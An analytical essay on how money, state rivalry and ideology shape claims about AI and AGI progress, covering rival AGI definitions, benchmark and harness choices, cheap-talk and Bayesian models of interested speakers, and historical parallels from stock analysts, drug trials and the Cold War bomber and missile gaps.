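# How money, national security and ideology shape claims about AI progress

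## Who makes claims about AI progress, and what they stand to gain

Claims about AI progress are public statements about what artificial intelligence systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. Many come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Investors, officials, academics, campaigners, journalists and independent testers make the rest. Few listeners can check these claims, yet a good deal of money and policy depends on them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that optimistic forecasts draw funding and talent into the field and signal urgency to regulators, while pessimistic ones may cut investment or encourage complacency. Most people who speak about AI progress therefore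 stand to gain or lose something depending on what their listeners believe.

Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Whether a claim about AGI is true often depends on the exact definition.

### Rival definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and can work in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), recounts this history. The term had little commercial value at that time. Goertzel recalls that people considered anyone who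 talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase", according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026).

Current definitions of AGI measure different things. OpenAI's charter defines it by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes that wording in a sample of definitions, along with a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure cognitive breadth instead. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they split into ten abilities worth 10% each, using a theory behind many human intelligence tests. On that scale GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025)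 scored 57%, and both scored zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and his colleagues say the score does not directly predict automation. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar skill.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several such definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychometric tests or skill acquisition. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A single author did all the scoring, and the results are dated because the evidence comes from 2024 and 2025. The disagreement continued after OpenAI released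 GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the research firm Forrester classed the model as an early form of "competent" AGI, while the AGI Society held that the published evidence did not yet support the label. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told him that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than today's models do.

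The choice of milestone can shift a forecast by decades. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

### Four kinds of claim

Test results are the easiest claims to check, because an outsider can in principle rerun the benchmark, the fixed set of tasks on which a lab reports its score. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The weak point is often the step from the score to a general conclusion. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers "a very specific part of AGI", and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI as a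 whole.

A milestone declaration announces that somebody has crossed a named threshold. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that at the Astra launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). It is hard to say what evidence could disprove such a statement. Readers also disagreed about whether he had made it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* took it as a company claim, while a contributor to Entrepreneur wrote in *AI Benchmark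 Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* that OpenAI had never called Astra AGI.

Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of frontier labs expected AGI within one to four years. Nobody can yet check such forecasts against an agreed outcome, so making a bold one carries little risk for a long time.

Labs also publish figures about their own productivity. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* shows that OpenAI had set the deadline itself and written the definition, "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". The company also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets that number as the amount of work handed to software agents, not the number of researchers they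 could replace. Anthropic has said that its model Claude writes 80% of its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review of that code has become the bottleneck, so the share of code written is weak evidence of how much faster the whole process runs.

Outsiders have the most trouble checking this last kind, because the company holds the commit logs and internal metrics. Sarma and colleagues warn that the evidence on AI's part in AI research comes largely from lab staff with reasons to exaggerate it. Honest self-reports can also be wrong. The paper cites a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers using early-2025 tools worked 19% slower with AI than without it, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved a great deal since, so the trial doesn't show how AI affects programmers' speed today,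 but it is still a good reason not to treat people's impressions of their own productivity as measurements.

### Who gains from which claim

The table lists what people in each position would gain if their audience believed them. It doesn't show their motives, since someone may have a great deal to gain from a claim and make it only because the evidence persuaded them.

| Speaker | Gain if people believe progress is fast | Gain if people believe progress is slow |
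|---|---|---|
| Lab executives | Investment, customers, recruits, a hearing in government | Lighter regulation; lower expectations before a launch |
| Lab researchers | Value of their shares; prestige and a sense that the work matters | Less public alarm about their work; standing with cautious colleagues |
| Investors and chip suppliers | Higher prices for what they already own; orders for hardware | Cheaper entry for those who have yet to buy |
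| Officials | Budgets, new powers, national prestige | Grounds for leaving an industry alone or putting off hard choices |
| Safety advocates | Urgency, donations, access to policymakers | More time for safeguards; a reputation for not crying wolf |
| Critics | Attention to job losses and concentrated power | Vindication of earlier doubts; support for rival research approaches |
| Journalists | A dramatic story; good relations with the labs | A debunking story; a name for independence |
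| Evaluators | Demand for new and harder tests | Continued relevance of tests that models still fail |

Every row has an entry on both sides, so knowing that someone has a stake is not enough to tell which way it might bias their claims. That also depends on their audience. An executive may want investors to expect a great deal and regulators to expect less. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation gains by denying risks and delaying action. It gives the example of a proposal for science-based AI policy in which five of the seventeen authors did not disclose their for-profit affiliations.

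Sometimes the stake is obvious. After the Astra launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" and added that 400,000 more graphics processors were coming online. The Entrepreneur contributor who mocked him for it argued that the software around a model matters more than the word AGI, and mentioned in passing that he is building an AI product himself. Evaluators can have a stake too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI, which sells training data, ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. The paper suggests that evaluators publicly disclose their financial incentives.

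Some statements about AI progress could strike an investor as good news about the product and a regulator as a reason to act. For example, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its figures on research acceleration the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

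### How a stake can bend a claim without a lie

People who make claims about AGI can also choose how to define it. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition also sets the point at which people can say "we have arrived", which can move valuations and trigger or defer regulation. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and that each company's definition tends to become tied to what its own model does best. Governments can also choose the terms. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) points out that the definition did not change with the word, and for now the new term covers exactly what the old one did in federal law. The next day, California's governor told state agencies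 to keep the old term.

The choice of test works in much the same way. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, recorded 62.7% for Astra with its own standard harness (the software around a model that manages its memory and tools) and 99.9% with a harness built on features from OpenAI. Both numbers are correct, and OpenAI's launch page led with the higher one. A sceptic can likewise quote whichever test models still fail. Burnell and colleagues propose private test questions and independent checks of the results, which would give both sides less room to pick favourable results. However, their list of ten faculties to test comes from inside a frontier lab.

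The timing of disclosures and claims also matters. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The company's use of the term AGI has also shifted. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the term after GPT-5 met a cool reception in August 2025. About a year later, Brockman was welcoming reporters to the AGI era. Capabilities had risen a lot in between, so the change doesn't prove opportunism, but each position suited the company at the time.

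Selective publication can inflate a result even when every published number is genuine. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. In the paper's simulations, testing ten private versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Even if ten versions are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, along a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level.

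Hiring creates another kind of selection effect, which can skew opinion within a group even if nobody changes their mind or shades their answers. In a made-up example, 300 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within ten years. They are keener than the others to work at a frontier lab, so 20% of them join one, compared with 5% of the other 700. The labs then employ 60 people who expect AGI within ten years and 35 who don't. A poll of lab staff would find 63% expecting it, compared with 30% of the whole field. A department or newsletter that attracts doubters would be skewed the other way.

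Of the ways interests shape claims, motivated reasoning is the hardest to see from outside. It is sincere belief that leans toward what the believer wants to be true, usually because people examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. A researcher whose savings are in company shares may read an ambiguous result as a breakthrough, while a professor who has spent ten years predicting a plateau may read it as a trick. Both are sincere, so asking about their sincerity won't reveal the bias. Vague terms make such biased readings easier, which is one reason to ask for a definition before arguing about when a milestone will be reached.

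### How to weigh an interested speaker

Some people gain by saying "AGI is near." How much their claim should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely they are to make it when it is true than when it is false. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a reader gives "AGI is near" a 20% chance. An executive would say it 90% of the time if it were true, and 60% of the time if it were false, because it helps with fundraising either way. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new probability is

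(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27%.

A second speaker has less to gain and is more guarded. She would say it 70% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Now the sum is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22, or about 64%.

The executive is more likely than the other speaker to say AGI is near when it really is (90% against 70%), but his claim is much weaker evidence because he is also far more likely to say so when it isn't (60% against 10%). The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between each speaker's two percentages, which is 1.5 for the executive and 7 for the other speaker. An interest in making the claim pulls this ratio down toward 1, the point at which the speaker would say the same thing whatever the facts and the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. The interest therefore weakens the claim as evidence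 but gives no reason to drop below 20%. "He profits from saying so" would be evidence that AGI is far off only if the speaker made the claim more often when it was false than when it was true.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that claims of human-like reasoning deserve scepticism because the people who profit most from them are also those who claim to know the research best. That is a good reason to be careful about trusting their testimony, but it doesn't settle whether the claims are true. Aguilera Briones gets this distinction about right, arguing that a criterion from somebody who profits by it is "not thereby false" but is less independent, and so less suitable as a public standard.

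By the same arithmetic, silence from a speaker with a stake in the claim is informative. If the executive has the chance to say that AGI is near and doesn't, the reader should lower their estimate from 20% to about 6%, because he would stay silent 40% of the time if the claim were false and only 10% of the time if it were true. If five executives like him judged independently and all said AGI was near, the reader's estimate should rise from 20% to about 65%. But lab staff and forecasters share social circles and incentives, as Sarma and colleagues note, and five people repeating one another provide little more evidence than one.

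In practice nobody knows these percentages. The most important one is how often a speaker makes the claim when it is false, and the best guide to it is probably what they said about earlier systems that disappointed. Readers can also avoid the problem if the claim can be checked directly. Once ARC Prize has run Astra on its own harness, a reader can use the 62.7% without relying on OpenAI's word.

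The same calculation applies to sceptics. If a critic would say "AGI is far off" 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, hearing the claim should raise a reader's confidence in it only from 80% to about 86%.

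## Whether financial stakes inflate the claims, and the case that insiders are sincere

A frontier lab has to raise money, hire researchers and order computers years before the systems it promises exist. Everyone who supplies these things acts on a belief about future progress, so a lab that strengthens this belief gains long before anyone can test it. People who think money inflates claims about AI start from this incentive, and defenders of the insiders rarely deny that it exists. They reply that insiders know more than anyone else, that some expected AGI before there was money in it, and that nobody would spend on this scale without believing the claims.

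### What expectations are worth to a lab

In 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. He replied that he had no idea, and that the company had made "a soft promise to investors" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. Brian Merchant opens *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, with this exchange and argues that for several years AGI stood in for a business plan.

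Merchant's evidence is a timeline of when OpenAI used the term "AGI". The company put AGI at the centre of its charter in April 2018, two months after it announced that Elon Musk, one of its main backers, was leaving. In March 2019 it restructured so that it could take investment, and in July it announced $1 billion from Microsoft under a headline about "beneficial AGI". In May 2024, after Scarlett Johansson accused it of copying her voice, it said it was training a model that would bring it closer to AGI. Merchant concludes that the term tends to appear at crucial points in the company's fundraising, or when it wants to remind the media what is at stake.

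The pattern is weaker than it looks. A company that constantly needs capital will make almost all its statements close to a funding round, and a timeline of selected announcements can't show whether it used the term less often between rounds. The largest deal Merchant covers, Microsoft's $10 billion in January 2023, came with a statement that didn't mention AGI. He also quotes Altman's account of early 2017, when the founders estimated how much computing AGI might need and realised it would cost billions of dollars a year, more than they could raise as a nonprofit. If that account is right, their belief about AGI led them to seek the money. Merchant doesn't accuse the founders of lying. He grants that many of them clearly believe in the risks of AI, but says this makes no difference because the talk works as marketing either way.

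The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry, made a broader version of the case in 2025. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people won't organise to solve climate change anyway. In the institute's view, the promise of AGI sustains investment in data centres even if nobody predicts when AGI will arrive. As evidence that the promise is shaky, the institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey dates from early 2025, and researchers who doubt that scaling will work may still expect another method to produce AGI soon. The institute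 has a stake too, because its case for regulating today's products is easier to make if AGI looks like a distraction.

The best-known statement of the view that financial stakes inflate claims about AI comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in 2024. In October 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the industry was building too many data centres, Karpathy said he kept seeing claims on Twitter that made no sense to him, and that "a lot of it is honestly just fundraising". He named no company, and he also blamed people who turn attention into money online. In the same answer he said he was still very bullish about the technology and doubted there was any overbuilding. He was bothered by very short timelines, which he had heard reputable people get wrong throughout his fifteen years in the field.

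An AI company's value can depend heavily on when investors expect AGI. Suppose they expect a company to be worth $3,000 billion if AGI arrives within ten years and $100 billion if it doesn't. If they put the chance at 20%, the company is worth 0.2 × 3,000 + 0.8 × 100 = $680 billion today, ignoring interest. If they raise the chance to 27%, it is worth $883 billion, and an employee who held $1 million of shares is about $300,000 richer.

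Actual prices have moved further than that. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Buyers had not yet agreed to the higher figure. On the same day Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Reuters had reported in August, also citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July.

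If those reports are right, the labs depend less on promises than they did. Merchant puts OpenAI's late-2024 valuation at $157 billion and its projected revenue at $3.4 billion, so investors were paying about $46 for each dollar of yearly sales. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, they would be paying about $20. Talk of AGI probably supports a smaller part of the price now than in 2019, when OpenAI had no revenue. But few people would pay 20 times a company's sales without expecting those sales to grow a lot.

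Recruitment gives labs another reason to sound confident. Merchant quotes a November 2015 email in which Musk suggested writing two versions of OpenAI's launch announcement, one that appealed to the general public and a longer, more technical one for recruits. Researchers want to work where the important discoveries will happen. If part of their pay comes in shares, a forecast that attracts them also raises the value of the lab's offer.

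### What an interested speaker can still convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more but wants something slightly different from the listener. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a simple numerical version.

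Let the truth be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here it could stand for how close AGI is, with 1 meaning very close. Only the speaker sees the number. The listener wants an estimate as near the truth as possible, while the speaker wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount, the bias, set here at 0.05. Both know this setup.

A speaker who wants to exaggerate can't credibly report exact numbers. If the listener took every number at face value, a speaker who saw 0.40 would report 0.45. The listener would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the speaker would add 0.10 instead, and this would continue until the numbers were meaningless. Broad categories can still be informative, because a speaker choosing between "middling" and "near" can't exaggerate by just a little, and moving up a category may push the listener's estimate further than the speaker wants.

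The boundaries between categories have to fall where the speaker doesn't care which one she picks. The listener's best estimate for any category is its midpoint. A speaker who sees a number exactly on a boundary wants an estimate equal to the boundary plus the bias, so that point must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If a(n−1), a(n) and a(n+1) are three boundaries in a row and b is the bias, this condition simplifies to

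a(n+1) = 2a(n) − a(n−1) + 4b.

Each category must therefore be 0.2 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias. With three categories, the widths are x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so x is about 0.13 and the boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47.

| Speaker says | Truth lies between | Listener's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Far" | 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Middling" | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
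| "Near" | 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

A speaker who sees 0.40 wants the listener to believe 0.45. If she says "middling", the listener will believe 0.30, and if she says "near", the listener will believe 0.73. Since 0.30 is closer to 0.45, she does better by telling the truth. A fourth category is impossible because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole scale. Even two categories require a bias below 0.25, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the speaker can't convey anything.

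In this model, the listener allows for the speaker's bias, so his estimates are less detailed but still right on average. With a bias of 0.05, the three categories still remove about 80% of his expected squared error. With a bias of 0.2, there are only two categories, with a boundary at 0.1, and they remove about 27%. The speaker then says "near" nine times out of ten, and only the rare "far" gives the listener much information. So an incentive to exaggerate isn't enough to show that hype inflates valuations. Some of the people buying shares must also underestimate how biased the speaker is.

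Some critics think an executive whose company depends on new funding will say AGI is near regardless of what he believes. In Wolitzky's notes, a speaker who wants the listener to reach the same conclusion regardless of the truth may be unable to convey any information. But he can still be credible when he makes comparisons. In one example, a seller has two products whose quality the customer doesn't know, and he doesn't mind which one the customer buys. If he says which is better, the customer has no reason to doubt him, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a lab might be believable when it says its model is better at coding than at writing, even if its praise for the model as a whole is uninformative.

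The model allows only one message, but AI labs make claims every few weeks. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that a longer conversation makes better outcomes possible for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35. For biases between 0.25 and about 0.35, repeated talk can convey something even though a single message would convey nothing. The model also assumes that nobody checks afterwards whether the speaker told the truth. Customers can try a lab's AI system once it is on sale, which should make exaggerating about finished products riskier than the model implies.

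To infer the truth from a biased speaker's claim, a listener has to know how large the bias is, and an investor can only guess at a lab's bias. The speaker also has to know the truth. A lab knows how its own system scored on a test, but it doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it can mislead people about the date while reporting exactly what it believes.

### Measured bias among stock analysts and in drug trials

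The best measurements of how money affects expert claims come from older professions. Stock analysts publish profit forecasts for companies that often pay fees to the analysts' own brokerage houses. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, used a database of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They couldn't see what the analysts earned, so they compared each analyst's past forecasts with moves to more or less prestigious houses.

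Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. Optimism also helped analysts' careers. Among analysts of similar accuracy, those who often forecast higher profits than their peers were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. If an analyst's employer was handling a company's share issue, accuracy mattered less for the analyst's career and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less between 1996 and 2000, during the dot-com boom, than in the ten years before.

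Those results show that houses rewarded optimism, but not that any analyst made a forecast more optimistic to get the reward. Employers may simply have found optimistic people more pleasant to work with. *Career concerns of banking analysts* gives more direct evidence of how analysts behaved by comparing forecasts from the same person. Analysts who covered banks made more optimistic first forecasts of the year for banks that might one day hire them, and more pessimistic last forecasts, presumably because banks like to beat the final forecast. They did neither for banks that were unlikely to hire them. The analysts with the strongest bias were also more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation.

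Medicine has more data on how funding relates to results. A 2012 review by Andreas Lundh and others, published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies of the question. It found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the plan for a later review of surgical trials. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies were positive, about 66 of every 100 industry-funded ones would be. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 update, which covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, reached the same or similar results.

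Industry-funded trials looked no worse than the rest on the reviewers' measures of quality, such as the risk of bias. One possible explanation they found for the industry bias was that the published conclusions went further than the data justified. A lab can do the same when it reports a genuine test score and then claims more about AGI than the score supports.

But a gap like this can arise without distortion. Drug companies choose which trials to fund, and they may choose the ones they expect to succeed. The pattern also varies between fields. Of 11 earlier studies of surgical specialties, five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six didn't. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and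 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, since doctors cite successful treatments more often than failed ones.

People can check claims in these trades much sooner than they can check AGI forecasts. A company publishes its profits within months of an analyst's forecast, and analysts still leaned toward what their employers wanted. Money therefore probably influences AGI forecasts at least as much as it does profit forecasts, although neither set of studies can show how much more.

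### What insiders know, and when they came to believe it

Insiders' best argument is that they have seen things that outsiders haven't. Lab staff use new models before the public does, and they know which experiments failed. Karpathy told Patel that he hadn't seen anyone convincingly solve a particular training problem, but conceded that the labs are fairly closed, "so who knows what they're doing now". An outsider who bases a forecast on released models is using evidence that is months old, which matters in a field that moves this fast.

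However, insiders who see a system early can still misjudge how long the remaining work will take. Karpathy rode in an early Waymo self-driving car in about 2014. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He then spent five years leading Tesla's self-driving programme, and in 2025 he still didn't consider the problem solved. He explains that getting a system to work 90% of the time is only the start, and that each further step, to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. Insiders can also expect too little. Merchant writes that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised OpenAI.

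Another drawback of private knowledge is that outsiders can't verify it. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos model to the public. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that the restriction stopped independent experts from evaluating the company's claims. She overstated the problem, because METR had tested an early version and added it to its public chart in May. But she was right that most experts had to rely on what Anthropic and a few chosen testers told them.

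Shane Legg's AGI forecast predates his stake in DeepMind, which also counts against the charge that money produced the insiders' beliefs. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded the company, Legg wrote in a blog post that he had expected roughly human-level AGI in about 2025 for the previous ten years. When he set out his beliefs more carefully, the most likely year was still 2025, the average was 2028, and he put a 90% chance on some year between 2018 and 2036. Google didn't buy DeepMind until 2014, and in 1999 hardly anyone could have made money by predicting AGI.

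Altman is a less clear example. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But by May of that year he was proposing an AI lab to Musk and arguing that someone other than Google should develop the technology first.

Legg's record clears him of one charge, but it doesn't show that the founders of AI labs are a fair sample of informed opinion. Investors' choices can skew that sample, just as hiring does. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and 100 honest people are thinking of starting a lab. Their guesses are normally distributed around 20 years, with a standard deviation of eight years. If investors back the ten who expect AGI soonest, those founders' guesses will average about six years. If a publisher signed up the ten who expect it latest to write sceptical books, their guesses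 would average about 34 years.

### Whether reputation and spending keep insiders honest

False claims can damage a reputation, and labs need theirs to attract staff and customers. Hong and Kubik's results partly support this argument, since inaccurate analysts did suffer for their errors. But they suffered less when there was most money to be made, during the boom and on share issues that their own employers were handling. Hong and Kubik cite Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch who championed dot-com shares. After those shares collapsed, the firm assigned him to cover Microsoft, a highly coveted job. Karpathy's remark that reputable people have been wrong about AI timelines for fifteen years also suggests that false claims don't always damage a reputation, because those people are evidently still reputable.

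Concern for reputation probably does more to discourage exaggeration when people can check a claim quickly, such as whether a model can fix a certain kind of software fault. A chief executive who says that AGI is three years away risks less, because if it doesn't come, he can say that progress was slightly slower than he had hoped, or that the models already meet a reasonable definition.

The last argument for sincerity is that AI companies back their claims with spending on data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Such spending is a costly signal, meaning an action that would be expensive for someone who didn't believe the claim behind it. A company that expected AI to stall would lose badly by spending so much.

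Investing in AGI can make sense even for someone who thinks it unlikely. Suppose an investment pays back ten times the money if AGI arrives and nothing if it doesn't. It breaks even at a 10% chance of AGI, so an investor who puts the chance at 15% should still buy. If the company's ordinary products would return half the money in any case, the break-even chance drops to about 5%. Heavy investment is therefore good evidence that serious people don't regard AGI as a fantasy, but much weaker evidence that they expect it soon. A firm that only wants to sell more cloud computing or advertising may not need to believe in AGI at all.

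It also matters whose money is at risk. When a lab spends investors' money, its executives share in the gains if AGI arrives, but outsiders bear most of the loss if it doesn't. Even the outsiders may risk less than the reported sums. Merchant explains that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of credits for its own cloud service, and that Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's sales. He thinks Microsoft stood to profit from nearly any outcome. Investors can also make part of their funding conditional on later events, as Amazon did with OpenAI.

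Insiders' decisions about their own money should reveal more. CNBC reported in October 2025, citing an unnamed source, that current and former OpenAI staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, although the company had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion. Some people inside OpenAI took the gap as a sign of confidence. It suggests that many employees expected the price to rise and passed up cash to wait for it. But a shareholder can expect the price to rise because other investors will become more excited about AGI, without expecting AGI itself. Those who sold may also have had reasons unrelated to AGI, such as buying a house.

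## How the race between states shapes what is said about capability

Investors fund expected AI progress because they hope to profit from it, while governments may fund it because they fear that a rival state will get there first. Critics of the AI industry argue that this fear inflates claims much as money does. Agencies can use the fear to ask for larger budgets, contractors to win orders, and labs to seek public money, electricity or lighter rules.

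The most useful message for all of them is that AGI is near and the rival is close behind. If AGI were decades away or the rival were far behind, a country could take its time and regulate its labs carefully. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies making this case in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

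### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Americans have overestimated a rival's technology before. By the usual account, ten of the new Bison heavy bombers flew past the stands at a Moscow air display in July 1955, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so spectators counted 28. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) treats the display as a classic attempt to exaggerate strength. Some Western analysts used the false count to forecast 800 Soviet bombers by 1960.

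By the summer of 1956 the US Air Force was claiming that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers, and Democrats in the Senate wanted to give the Air Force an extra $1.16 billion. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, called the effort "phony", according to *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a newspaper report of 21 June. He turned out to be right, but he had a budget to defend and no photographs to support him, since the first U-2 spy plane didn't cross the Soviet Union until two weeks later.

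The CIA (1992) recounts in an internal history that the July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any. The White House then refused the Air Force's requests for more B-52 bombers, but it couldn't reveal the photographs. When the CIA began giving out lower figures that November, some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the earlier figures to get more funding, or that the White House had lowered the new ones to save money. They had no good way to tell which without the photographs.

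The missile gap came next, after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap was a comparison between the missiles the United States planned to have and those it estimated the Soviet Union would have. The estimates below come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, and the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

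| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBM strength around mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | US agencies jointly | As many as 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | US agencies jointly | 140–200 launchers |
| 1960 | Air Force | About 200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 |
| September 1961 | US agencies jointly | 10–25 launchers |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers |

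The CIA later concluded that even 10–25 was somewhat high.

Bird and Bird point out that the worst exaggeration came from the service most likely to benefit from it. The Air Force flew the bombers and ran most of the American ICBM programme, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave low estimates. Opposition politicians used leaked estimates against President Eisenhower. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his own reasons to exaggerate. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts were treating this as fact.

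Those interests explain why the services disagreed, but not why all their estimates were too high. Even the Army and Navy expected at least twice as many launchers as the agencies settled on in September 1961, and the estimate from the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, fell between theirs and the Air Force's. The CIA's own review attributes the error to a lack of evidence. Analysts could follow Soviet test flights but couldn't see production or deployment, and they reasoned that finding no launchers didn't mean there were none. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, admitted in a draft briefing of February 1961 that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers, but did so because the threat seemed too serious to leave them out. Rivalry between states can therefore distort estimates even when the estimators have no financial interest in them, because officials demand a figure before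 anyone has the evidence for one.

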